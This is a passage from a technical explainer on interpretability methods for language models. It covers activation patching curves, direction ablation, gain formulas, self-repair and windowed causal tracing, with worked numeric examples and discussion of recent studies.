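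Now suppose that the same transfer happens in equal quarters over layers 3, 4, 5 and 6, and that a continuous score adds up the quarters. A patch at the input of layer 5 carries the half transferred by layers 3 and 4, and layers 5 and 6 then transfer the other half from the Colosseum.

| | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | L6 | L7 | L8 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One move:** patch at the layer's input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
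| **One move:** change across the layer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| **Quarters:** patch at the layer's input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Quarters:** change across the layer | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | |

The patching scores form a cumulative curve because each score includes the effects of all earlier layers. Subtracting each score from the next gives an incremental curve, which shows each layer's own contribution. The single move appears as a step in the cumulative curve and a peak in the incremental curve, while the gradual move appears as a ramp and a plateau, respectively.

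A flat stretch in a cumulative curve therefore means that those layers made no net transfer to the patched position, while in an incremental curve it means that they contributed equally. Layers 7 and 8 are on the highest part of the cumulative curve but do none of the transfer.

The score depends on the position patched as well as the layer. Patching the subject token in the first model gives the reverse step, with a score of 1 up to the input of layer 5 and 0 afterwards. Patching every position at once gives 1 at every depth, because the remaining layers then compute the same thing as in the run on the Louvre. One network with one transfer can therefore produce a rising step, a falling step or a level line.

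The ends of these curves are fixed in advance. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) notes that patching the embedding of the changed token must restore the answer completely, and so must patching the last token after the final layer. Only the depth at which the effect leaves the changed token and appears at the last token is informative.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found a close match in Llama to the eight-layer example, using questions about which day or month comes a given number of steps after another. The number of steps reached the last token at layer 15. Patching the starting day at its own position stopped working after about layer 17, and the result appeared at the last token around layer 18. Whole-stream patching could not transfer the starting day alone at the last token, because the number was already there when the day arrived.

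A transfer can also be partly gradual. *Represented but misread* (2026) exchanged states between a base model and a further-trained version of it while both processed the same text. From layer 14 onwards, exchanging states at the text positions had no effect, and the positions after the text carried the difference between the models. Below layer 12, several groups of positions contributed, and exchanging all of them had the clearest effect.

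The curve can rise and then fall when a researcher tracks an intermediate result instead of the final answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tracked a pointer that a vision-language model uses on the way to its answer. Patching one word moved the pointer in 36 percent of cases around layer 20, but the effect faded after that because later attention heads had already read the pointer. At a later colon, the effect peaked at 79 percent at layer 24, and from layer 30 the same patch copied the answer itself. The drop after the first peak shows when other positions had picked up the pointer, and isn't evidence that the model erased it.

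The maximum of a cumulative curve does not reliably show which layer performs a computation. *Negative Before Positive* (2026), a study of how models process positive and negative sentiment, patches the stream at each layer and treats the layer with the largest effect as the place where the signal is most concentrated. In the eight-layer example, the transfer takes place in layer 5, but the curve first reaches its maximum at the input of layer 6 and keeps that value through the output.

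A perfectly flat curve may come from a programming error. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026), patching one model at any layer produced more than full recovery because the software had misnumbered the model's layers, so each patch inserted a nearly finished state.

### Patching one component's output

A component patch replaces only what one layer, attention step or MLP adds to the accumulated stream. In the eight-layer example, patching each layer's contribution at the last token gives the incremental curve directly. The curve is 1 at layer 5 for the single move and 0.25 at each of layers 3–6 for the gradual one.

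The two ways of computing an incremental curve agree only if layers' contributions are additive, meaning that the effect of one layer's output doesn't depend on what else is in the stream. Subtracting neighbouring whole-stream scores measures what layer 5 adds when the stream already contains everything from the Louvre run up to that point. Patching only layer 5's output measures what it adds to a stream from the Colosseum run.

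Running both kinds of sweep is therefore worthwhile. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does so at all 36 layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, patching the whole stream, the attention output and the MLP output separately. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the whole-stream curve rises steeply but the attention curve is low. Many attention steps may each have contributed a little to the rise, or the MLPs may have produced most of it.

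The result also depends on what replaces the component's output. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) compares setting the outputs of selected attention heads to zero with replacing them with their average on prompts of the opposite kind. Zeroing removes the heads' information, but the model's output may hardly change if other components still carry it. Replacement inserts conflicting information, which can change the model's output even when the other components are intact. The same head could therefore score near zero on a curve measured by zeroing and high on one measured by replacement.

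Researchers can also block a route between positions instead of a component. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) stopped the answer positions in a small arithmetic model from attending to a particular input digit at selected layers, to test at which layers the model needs access to that digit. A separate patch left the route open but changed what it carried, to test what information the model gets through it.

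### Ablating one direction

The narrowest of the six interventions removes a single direction from the stream. Researchers usually find the direction with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read some variable off the stream at one layer. If w is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the ablation replaces the state x with

x′ = x − (x · w)w.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that the ablation doesn't remove the variable, so neither a large drop in the model's accuracy nor the absence of one shows whether the model needed the variable. Jiang trained a fresh probe on the ablated states of small models, and it recovered the original probe accuracy. In one transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, probe accuracy was 1.000 before and after ablation. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, model and training run, probe accuracy stayed within 0.02 of its original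 value.

For example, suppose the stream stores a variable y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. Whether the model's accuracy falls depends on which copy the later layers use. Either way, y is still in the stream, so the test can't show whether the model needs it.

Jiang's alternative fits a probe, removes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe beats chance or the procedure reaches a limit. Jiang then deletes all the collected directions together and compares the damage with that from deleting equally large sets of random directions.

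On parity, the task of tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones, this reversed the earlier result. Deleting one direction where the probe was most accurate had reduced above-chance accuracy by 3.6 percent in Pythia-160M and by 0.02 percent in Mamba-130M, a recurrent model without attention. Deleting the larger sets reduced it by 71 percent in Pythia and 89 percent in Mamba, while deleting random sets reduced it by less than 3 percent.

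These larger figures are less certain than the refitting result. Jiang trained each model four times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation across seeds was 35 percentage points for Pythia and 19 for Mamba. In the pretrained models, probe accuracy fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases before the limit of 256 directions, so the erasure was incomplete. A linear probe would also miss a variable that the model encodes nonlinearly. A model's dependence on some directions at a layer doesn't show that the layer computed them.

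Single-direction ablation measures how much removing one direction damages the output. Jiang plotted this damage against depth for the bracket task, alongside probe accuracy. The damage is the percentage of above-chance accuracy lost, with standard deviations over four seeds.

| Model | Layer the probe reads best | Drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Drop there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6 ± 3.9 | 7 | 30.2 ± 19.0 |
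| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8 ± 4.5 | 9 | 21.2 ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 19 | 46.3 ± 19.9 |

In each model, the probe peaks at a later layer than the damage. The evidence is strongest for Mamba, where a cut at the most readable layer does almost no damage. For Pythia-160M, the spread across four seeds at layer 7 is too wide to firmly place the damage peak there rather than at layer 11. The separation also appeared only on the bracket task. On the parity and permutation tasks, both of Pythia-160M's peaks fell at layer 11, although the drops were small.

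Probe accuracy may not identify a single best layer. On the bracket task, probes on Jiang's four-layer models reached an accuracy of 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. In the small Mamba model, the nominal best was layer 2 for two seeds and layer 3 for the other two. Ablation reduced performance by 12–14 percent at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3. The measured effect of ablating the "best" layer therefore depends on how the software breaks ties, which looks like variation between models when results are averaged over seeds. To avoid this, Jiang takes the earliest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum accuracy.

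### Restoring a state and corrupting it

Patching uses a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, which doesn't. A researcher can copy a state from the clean run into the corrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns (restoring, or denoising), or copy a state from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks (corrupting, or noising).

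In 2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* tested only restoring and left the comparison with corrupting to future work. A year later, Heimersheim and Nanda explained that restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary to maintain that behaviour. They used logic gates to show that neither result implies the other.

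The gate example also applies to layers. Suppose layer 3 brings one piece of information to the last token, layer 5 independently brings another, and layer 7 combines them into the answer. In one version of the model, layer 7 needs both pieces (an AND gate), and in the other, either piece is enough (an OR gate). The corrupted prompt makes both pieces wrong.

| Sweep at the last token | Layer 7 needs both pieces | Either piece is enough |
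|---|---|---|
| Restore one layer's output | No effect at layer 3 or 5 | Full effect at 3 and at 5 |
| Corrupt one layer's output | Full effect at 3 and at 5 | No effect at layer 3 or 5 |
| Restore the whole stream | Step at layer 5 | Step at layer 3 |
| Corrupt the whole stream | Step at layer 3 | Step at layer 5 |

Layer 7 has a full effect in both single-layer sweeps. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this case because a late component's clean output already reflects the clean version of everything before it. Restoring layer 7 alone brings back the answer, but the model still needed layers 3 and 5 to produce it.

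The first row also shows why a null result is hard to interpret. With an AND gate, layer 3 carries relevant information, but restoring it changes nothing because the other piece is still wrong. *PatchLens* (2026), a tool that presents patching to non-experts, would incorrectly interpret this unchanged output as meaning that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, offers both directions and labels them as tests of necessity and sufficiency.

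*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact relation between the two. Y is the model's score in each of four runs, two with a patch and two without.

restoring effect = Y(corrupted run, component restored) − Y(corrupted run)

corrupting effect = Y(clean run) − Y(clean run, component corrupted)

interaction = corrupting effect − restoring effect

The interaction measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. For layer 3 in the AND version, the restoring effect is 0 and the corrupting effect is 1, so the interaction is 1. In the OR version, the interaction is −1. When contributions add, as in the eight-layer example, the interaction is 0, and restoring and corrupting give the same curve.

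In real models the interaction can be large enough to change the order in which components rank. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by both effects on several tasks. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell to 0.15 for GPT-2 Medium on a task about people's names and to 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on a task comparing years. They ranked heads, not whole layers, but the formula applies to any component, including a layer's output.

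The choice of prompts therefore affects how much the restoring and corrupting curves differ. Measuring the difference takes little compute. The two unpatched runs are the same for every layer, so each pair of prompts needs only two patched runs per layer.

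## How later layers shape the curve

When a researcher disturbs one layer, every later layer can pass the disturbance on, amplify it, transform it or cancel it before it reaches the output. In a 32-layer model, the height of the curve at layer 10 therefore also depends on layers 11 to 32.

### The gain formula

For small disturbances, this dependence has an exact form. Suppose a researcher adds a vector v(k) to the residual stream just before layer k. If v(k) is small enough, doubling it doubles the change in the layer's output, so the layer acts on the disturbance like a matrix, called the layer's Jacobian, J(k). The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the stream after the layer changes with coordinate j of the stream before it. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) uses the Jacobian as the local linear description of a layer.

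After layer k the disturbance has become J(k)v(k), and after layer k+1 it has become J(k+1)J(k)v(k). At the end, a readout vector c converts the change in the final stream into a change in the outcome measure, such as a logit difference. If v(k) has length 1, the gain at layer k is

g(k) = c · J(L) J(L−1) … J(k+1) J(k) v(k)

where L is the last layer. The Jacobian of layer 30 appears in the gain for every layer up to 30, so one unusual late layer can raise or lower the whole curve before it.

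Since each layer adds its output f to the stream, its Jacobian is J(k) = I + F(k). Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and F(k) is the Jacobian of f. A layer that doesn't respond to the disturbance has F(k)v = 0 and passes it on intact. If the researcher adds the same vector v at every layer, neighbouring points on the curve differ by

g(k) − g(k+1) = c · J(L) … J(k+1) F(k) v,

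which is layer k's own response to v, as the later layers transmit it. The change from one point to the next therefore says more about a single layer than the height does. Most steering sweeps use a different vector at each layer, however, and then the difference also includes the change of vector.

Deleting a layer subtracts its output f(x(k)) from the stream, so the formula also gives a first estimate of a deletion curve. A layer scores low if it writes a lot in directions that later layers don't use, and high if it writes a little in a direction that they amplify. The estimate can be poor because deleting a layer is often too large a change for the linear approximation.

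Later layers can greatly change a disturbance introduced earlier. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compares steering vectors learned separately at different layers, which improved performance by similar amounts. The shift that an early vector caused at later layers was nearly orthogonal to the vectors learned at those layers, yet steering at most layers produced a similar shift at the final layer. The curve was flat because different vectors, acting through different intermediate changes, led to much the same result.

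### A hump from identical layers

In a hypothetical 32-layer network, the residual stream has only two coordinates, a and b. Every layer keeps 0.873 of a, moves 0.097 of a into b, and keeps 0.97 of b. The output depends only on b, and the researcher adds 1 to a.

If the researcher does this just before the last layer, 0.097 reaches the output. With two layers remaining, the next layer moves 0.097 into b, of which 0.094 survives the last layer. The last layer moves another 0.085, for a total of 0.179. With n layers remaining, the sum comes to

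gain = 0.97ⁿ − 0.873ⁿ.

| Disturbance added before | Layers remaining (n) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 31 | 0.37 |
| Layer 9 | 24 | 0.44 |
| Layer 13 | 20 | 0.48 |
| **Layer 19** | **14** | **0.50** |
| Layer 25 | 8 | 0.45 |
| Layer 29 | 4 | 0.30 |
| Layer 32 | 1 | 0.10 |

A disturbance that enters late has too few layers left to move from a to b. One that enters early moves across almost completely, but b then loses 3 percent at every layer. The effect is therefore largest for a disturbance that enters at layer 19, a relative depth of 0.59. Every layer in this example works the same way, so an interior maximum alone doesn't show a stage, though a researcher who saw this peak on a real curve might well take it for a stage in the middle of the network.

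Small changes to the example produce other familiar shapes. If the researcher adds 1 to b instead of a, the gain is 0.97ⁿ, which rises from 0.38 before layer 1 to 0.97 before layer 32. If each layer instead keeps all of b and moves 0.127 of a into it, adding 1 to a gives a gain of 1 − 0.873ⁿ. This curve stays above 0.93 through layer 13, which looks like an early plateau, and then falls to 0.13 before layer 32.

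Moving the readout would show that the hump's position in this network depends on where b is measured. If the researcher measured b after layer 24 instead of layer 32, the maximum would move to layer 11, because it always lies 14 layers before the readout. If layer 19 alone converted a into b, the curve would have an edge at layer 19 for any readout after it.

Layers in real networks do differ, as Garcia's replacement distances show for GPT-2 Medium. The example shows only that a hump can arise without those differences, so the hump is not evidence of them.

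### Predicting measured curves

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested how well the gain formula predicts real curves. They used three sizes of GPT-2 and ten two-way classification tasks, including toxicity, irony and sentiment. At each layer, they computed a class direction by subtracting the average last-token state for one class from the average for the other and scaling the difference to length 1. To measure the gain, they ran the model once with 0.1 times this vector added before the layer and once with it subtracted, then compared the final scores. The score is the projection of the last token's final state onto the final layer's class direction, so the gain measures a change in representation, not in the text the model writes.

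To predict the same curves, Nettasinghe and Joseph replaced the network with a much smaller linear model. The model keeps 32 of the 1,280 dimensions in GPT-2 large's stream. One is the class direction, and the other 31 are directions that steering disturbances tend to reach as they pass through the layers. The researchers computed a reduced Jacobian for each layer and prompt, multiplied the matrices as in the gain formula, and averaged the resulting curves. They then measured the real gains on different prompts.

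| Model | Mean Spearman correlation | Mean Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The Spearman correlation compares how the two curves rank the layers, and the Pearson correlation also accounts for the sizes of the gains. For GPT-2 large, the linear model reproduced late ramps, broad plateaus from the middle layers on, and curves that rise and fall. The best layer differed between tasks. The agreement held over a wide range of doses, which suggests that the linear approximation was valid for these measurements.

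The linear model also predicted how doses at several layers combine. Nettasinghe and Joseph gave each layer a dose in proportion to its predicted gain. When every layer got the same dose instead, reaching the same final score often took a sum of squared doses two to five times as large.

These results support the gain formula as an account of steering curves, at least for small doses in GPT-2 large, but they don't show what any layer does. The reduced Jacobians come from the model itself and differ from layer to layer, with about a thousand entries in each. They contain the effects of any stages the network has, so the prediction works equally well whether or not there are stages. Accurately predicting a peak therefore isn't evidence for or against a stage there.

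The trend with size is also less certain than the result for GPT-2 large, because it covers three models from one family and is clear in the average over tasks but not in every task. Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest that wider networks may respond more regularly to small disturbances, but didn't test this explanation.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses even less detail about the layers. It fits a single linear map from the state at the steered layer to the state at a later one, using only runs without steering. Multiplying a steering vector by this map forecasts the later shift, and classifiers trained on the later states indicate which behaviours the shift should affect. Because the method doesn't describe the layers in between separately, its forecasts can't identify what each of them contributes.

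### A growing stream and a fixed dose

The residual stream usually gets longer with depth, because every layer adds to it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) works through the simplest case, in which the added vectors all have the same length and are orthogonal to each other. The length of their sum then grows with the square root of their number, so after 64 additions the stream is eight times as long as one contribution. The report's own design divides by that square root to keep the length roughly constant.

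Layers respond mainly to the direction of the stream, because a normalization step rescales the stream before each layer reads it. This step "discards magnitude and keeps direction" (*Leverage Is Not Reach*, 2026). A dose therefore affects the next layer mainly by turning the stream. An orthogonal dose of length 10 turns a stream of length 20 by about 27 degrees, but it turns a stream of length 100 by less than 6 degrees. Because the stream is longer at later layers, a fixed dose is smaller relative to the stream there.

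The Jacobians in the gain formula include the derivative of the normalization step, which Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026) write out in *Closed Gates Leak*. This derivative contains the factor 1/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the stream, so each layer responds less to the same added vector as the stream grows. But only the final normalization rescales the part of the dose that travels straight to the output, so that part has the same effect wherever the researcher adds it.

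Switching from fixed to relative doses can move the peak even when the network stays the same. Suppose the gain is 0.5 per unit of dose at layer 10, where the stream has length 20, and 0.2 at layer 30, where it has length 100. With a dose of 1 at each layer, the effects are 0.5 at layer 10 and 0.2 at layer 30, so layer 10 has the larger effect. With a dose equal to 1 percent of the stream's length, the effects are 0.1 and 0.2, so layer 30 has the larger effect.

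How fast the stream grows depends on the architecture. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes a design that controls the length of each update, making the stream about 120 times shorter than in an ordinary model. With a fixed dose, the two models' curves could differ greatly even if their layers did similar work.

Researchers have tried several remedies. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the dose as a fraction of the stream's length at the steered layer and token, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) sets it as a fraction of the typical difference between the model's states for different clinical categories. The two units can give very different values for the same dose. If the stream has length 100 and the categories typically differ by 5, a dose of 10 is a tenth of the stream's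 length but twice the typical difference.

Scaling the dose to the stream doesn't make layers fully comparable either. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B with features from sparse autoencoders, networks that break a state into a small number of active directions. They multiplied the steering coefficient by the length of the stream at each layer, then looked for the smallest coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The stream's length was about 75 at layer 22 and 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficient produced a push about 2.5 times as large at layer 24.

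At layer 22, 73 of the 100 features reached the threshold. At layer 24, the model's output became incoherent over so much of the range that Khan and colleagues left the layer out of their main analysis. Their main finding was that features with many similar neighbours were easier to steer. At layer 22, neighbour density had a correlation of −0.51 with the coefficient needed, but at layer 24 the correlation was −0.13 and not statistically significant.

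Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the larger disturbance. But the residual stream was larger by the same factor, so the disturbance's relative size hadn't changed and can't alone explain why layer 24 failed. A disturbance so close to the output may leave the model too few layers to correct it, though the experiment didn't test that. A researcher who saw only the drop between layers 22 and 24 could easily mistake it for the end of a refusal stage.

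### Damping by the next layer

In many models, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the average cosine similarity was about −0.2, so the vectors pointed partly in opposite directions. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show it.

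Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit. If so, the cancellation would show where a model makes particular decisions. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found a less selective cause in models with gated MLPs, where one set of signals controls how much of another gets through. The usual gates are slightly negative when closed, so they let through a small reversed copy of the input. On average, the next gated MLP reduced a direction by 15 to 46 percent of its size. It damped the previous layer's output less than it damped that layer's output at another token, which is hard to reconcile with targeted removal.

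They also tested the cause directly by continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of the gate. The average cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021. After the same extra training with an unchanged gate, it was −0.170. The model became somewhat worse at predicting text, but the comparison is good evidence that the leaking gates produce the cancellation.

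Damping tends to weaken early disturbances more because they pass through more layers, which raises the layer curve at late layers relative to early ones. But disturbances grew along a fifth to a third of directions, so the same network can give a rising curve for one steering vector and a falling curve for another.

### Self-repair

Damping also reduces the effect of removing a layer, which is one form of self-repair. Suppose a layer adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher removes the earlier layer, the later layer no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

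In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer's importance in two ways, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit by itself. The total effect is how much that logit changed when they replaced the layer's output with one from another prompt. For most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since losing a layer can also disrupt later ones.

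Two responses in later layers explained the gap. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the most likely token's logit lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together offset about 70 percent of the loss. This self-repair occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training. Some researchers had thought dropout caused self-repair.

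Self-repair can flatten a real peak in the curve. Suppose layers 9, 10 and 11 contribute 1.5, 5 and 1.5 to the right answer's logit. If later layers restore 70 percent of layer 10's contribution and nothing for the other two, deleting any one of the three lowers the logit by 1.5. If they restore 70 percent for all three, the drops are 0.45, 1.5 and 0.45, so the peak remains but is smaller. Repair therefore changes the shape of the curve only when the fraction restored differs between layers. It generally does, because the last layers have few or no layers after them to compensate.

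*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. It found self-repair in several model families, but the repair was partial and very uneven. For the same head in Pythia-410M, later components restored almost nothing on some tokens and more than the head had contributed on others. An average over prompts can hide this variation. If a layer's loss is 4 on half the prompts and 0 on the other half, where repair is complete, the curve shows 2, which doesn't match the loss on any prompt.

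Some of the repair came from normalization. Removing a head often shortens the final stream, and normalization then scales up what remains, including other support for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this accounts for up to about 30 percent of self-repair. For one head in Pythia-160M, zeroing its output shortened the stream on every token tested, while replacing it with an output from unrelated text shortened the stream on 91 percent of them. The choice of ablation therefore affects both the damage and the repair.

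#### Repair as a standing response

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that the response is already at work before anyone removes anything. They had four models judge factual statements true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They then changed these neurons gradually, on a scale λ where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway to the value for the opposite statement, and −1 is that opposite value. The contribution E of a later component to the verdict followed a straight line,

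E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the altered neurons, and γ is the strength of the link to them.

A component with a negative slope γ is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the verdict more strongly the more the main neurons support it. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses fairly well, whereas a backup that switched on only after some threshold would have produced a bend.

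The straight line also explains how a component can seem dormant. If own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes nothing in the normal run, 0.5 at the halfway point and 1 when the signal is reversed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looks for backups by comparing each component's importance before and after removing the main ones. A component that matters only after the removal could be a true backup, or its own and γ terms could happen to cancel in the normal run. Only measurements at intermediate doses can distinguish the two cases.

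If Ahmad and colleagues are right, much of self-repair comes from the network's ordinary gain rather than a special response to damage. Their evidence comes mainly from one task and from components with an easily read link to words for truth and falsity. They also tested attention heads in GPT-2 small on a task about people's names, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line. In an image model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* found that compensation depended on what the removed block had computed and not just on the size of the disturbance, which is consistent with compensation being tied to a particular signal.

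Their dose scale also shows why zeroing a component is hard to interpret. If a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and −6 on its false partner, zeroing it moves it halfway to the false statement's value. If the values are 6 and 0, zeroing moves it all the way. If they are 6 and 4, the midpoint is 5, and zeroing moves the neuron five times as far past the midpoint as the false statement would. A sweep that zeroes each layer in turn can therefore apply a different dose at every layer and on every prompt.

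#### Repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how repair changes with model size. They used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should answer "Mary". In each Pythia model, they removed enough of the attention heads that retrieve the right name to take away a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. Then they repeated the experiment while holding the main compensating heads at their normal outputs.

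| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Loss at the output | Loss with compensating heads held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the three smaller models, the output improved slightly after the removal, so an ablation would have made important heads look useless. In the three larger ones, more than half of the removed contribution showed up as a loss. Much of the difference came from heads that lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. These heads act strongly in the 410M model and weakly in the 12B model, so the larger model has less suppression to reduce after the removal. A layer may therefore look more important in a large model than in a small one because later layers compensate less for its loss.

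Holding the compensating heads fixed restores most of the hidden loss in the smallest model, and the same method could correct a layer curve. But fixing a head's output also disturbs whatever depends on that head, and in the 2.8B model this raised the loss to twice the removed contribution. Holding every later component fixed would prevent repair but leave only the direct effect. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers have almost no direct effect even though ablating them does a lot of damage, so a curve of direct effects would miss most of what early layers do.

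## What a sharp peak shows

Later layers can move a peak or create one, so a peak can't show where an operation happens without other evidence. One study of how models look up information traced facts to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, but the peak for a particular fact turned out to be almost useless for choosing which layer to edit. Another study traced a lookup to a few attention layers, and its follow-up experiments largely confirmed the location.

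### Tracing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) examines where a model recalls a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that runs the same prompt three times.

1. In the **clean run**, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the researchers save its internal states.
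2. In the **corrupted run**, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise is three times as large as the usual spread of the embeddings, so the model can hardly tell which landmark the prompt is about.
3. In the **restored run**, they use the same noisy embeddings but overwrite the state at one position and layer with the clean one. The rest of the model then runs as usual.

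The score for that position and layer, called the restoring effect, is how much the right answer's probability rises from the corrupted run to the restored run.

Meng and colleagues averaged this over 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted run, so a full recovery would be about 18.6 percentage points. When they restored the whole stream at the last token of the subject, recovery peaked at 8.7 points, at layer 15 of 48. Recovery was necessarily also large in the last layers at the prompt's final token.

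Because whole-stream scores are cumulative, Meng and colleagues also restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten consecutive layers at once and plotted the result at the middle of the window. The MLP curve peaked at 6.6 points for the window centred on layer 17. The attention curve at the same token reached only 1.6 points.

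A further experiment by Meng and colleagues gives better evidence than the height of either peak. They restored the whole stream again, but kept the MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer now did little, while restoring a higher layer worked about as well as before. Freezing attention in the same way did not cause this change. The effect of the clean state at a low layer therefore seems to depend on the middle MLPs.

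"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes, based on its causal tracing results, that each middle MLP layer recalls some properties of the subject, that these outputs add up in the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers copies the total to the last token. It also conjectures that any middle MLP layer could store any given fact. Both claims concern a range of layers, even though the curve peaks at a single layer.

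To test it, Meng and colleagues developed an editing method called ROME, which changes one MLP's output matrix so that the subject's vector retrieves a new fact. In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the new, false answer more likely than the true one in all test prompts and in 96.4 percent of paraphrases. On average, the edits worked best in middle layers at the subject's last token. They took this as confirmation of the tracing results.

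### What a ten-layer window does to a peak

Each window runs from four layers below its centre to five layers above it. Suppose only layer 17 recalls the fact, and restoring it gives a score of 1. Every window centred on layers 12 to 21 contains layer 17, so all ten score 1. The curve has a flat top ten layers wide, although nine of those layers play no part in recalling the fact.

Now suppose that layers 12 to 21 each contribute a tenth of the total effect and that these contributions add. Only the window centred on layer 16 contains all ten layers, so the curve rises to a sharp peak there and falls off evenly on both sides.

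| Centre of window | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Layer 17 does everything** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Layers 12–21 share it equally** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

This kind of curve therefore has a plateau when the source is a single layer and a pointed peak when the computation is spread evenly over ten layers, which is the opposite of how these shapes are usually read.

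If the effects add, a researcher can partly undo the smearing. Moving the window up by one layer brings in a new layer at the top and drops one at the bottom, so

score(c+1) − score(c) = e(c+6) − e(c−4),

where c is the centre and e(l) is the effect of restoring layer l alone. In the first example the score jumps between centres 11 and 12, where layer 17 enters the window, and drops between 21 and 22, where it leaves.

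In GPT-2 XL, single-layer effects don't simply add. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compared the windowed curve with the sum of the single-layer effects in each window, and found that the windowed peak was typically at least 20 percent higher. This held for several window sizes, outcome measures and ways of corrupting the prompt. The peak at layer 15 was fairly weak with single layers and became more pronounced as the window grew.

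We would expect this from a group of layers that work like an AND gate. A ten-layer window is a sensible way to detect such a group, but its score applies to all ten layers together and can't be assigned to the middle layer.

### Editing away from the peak

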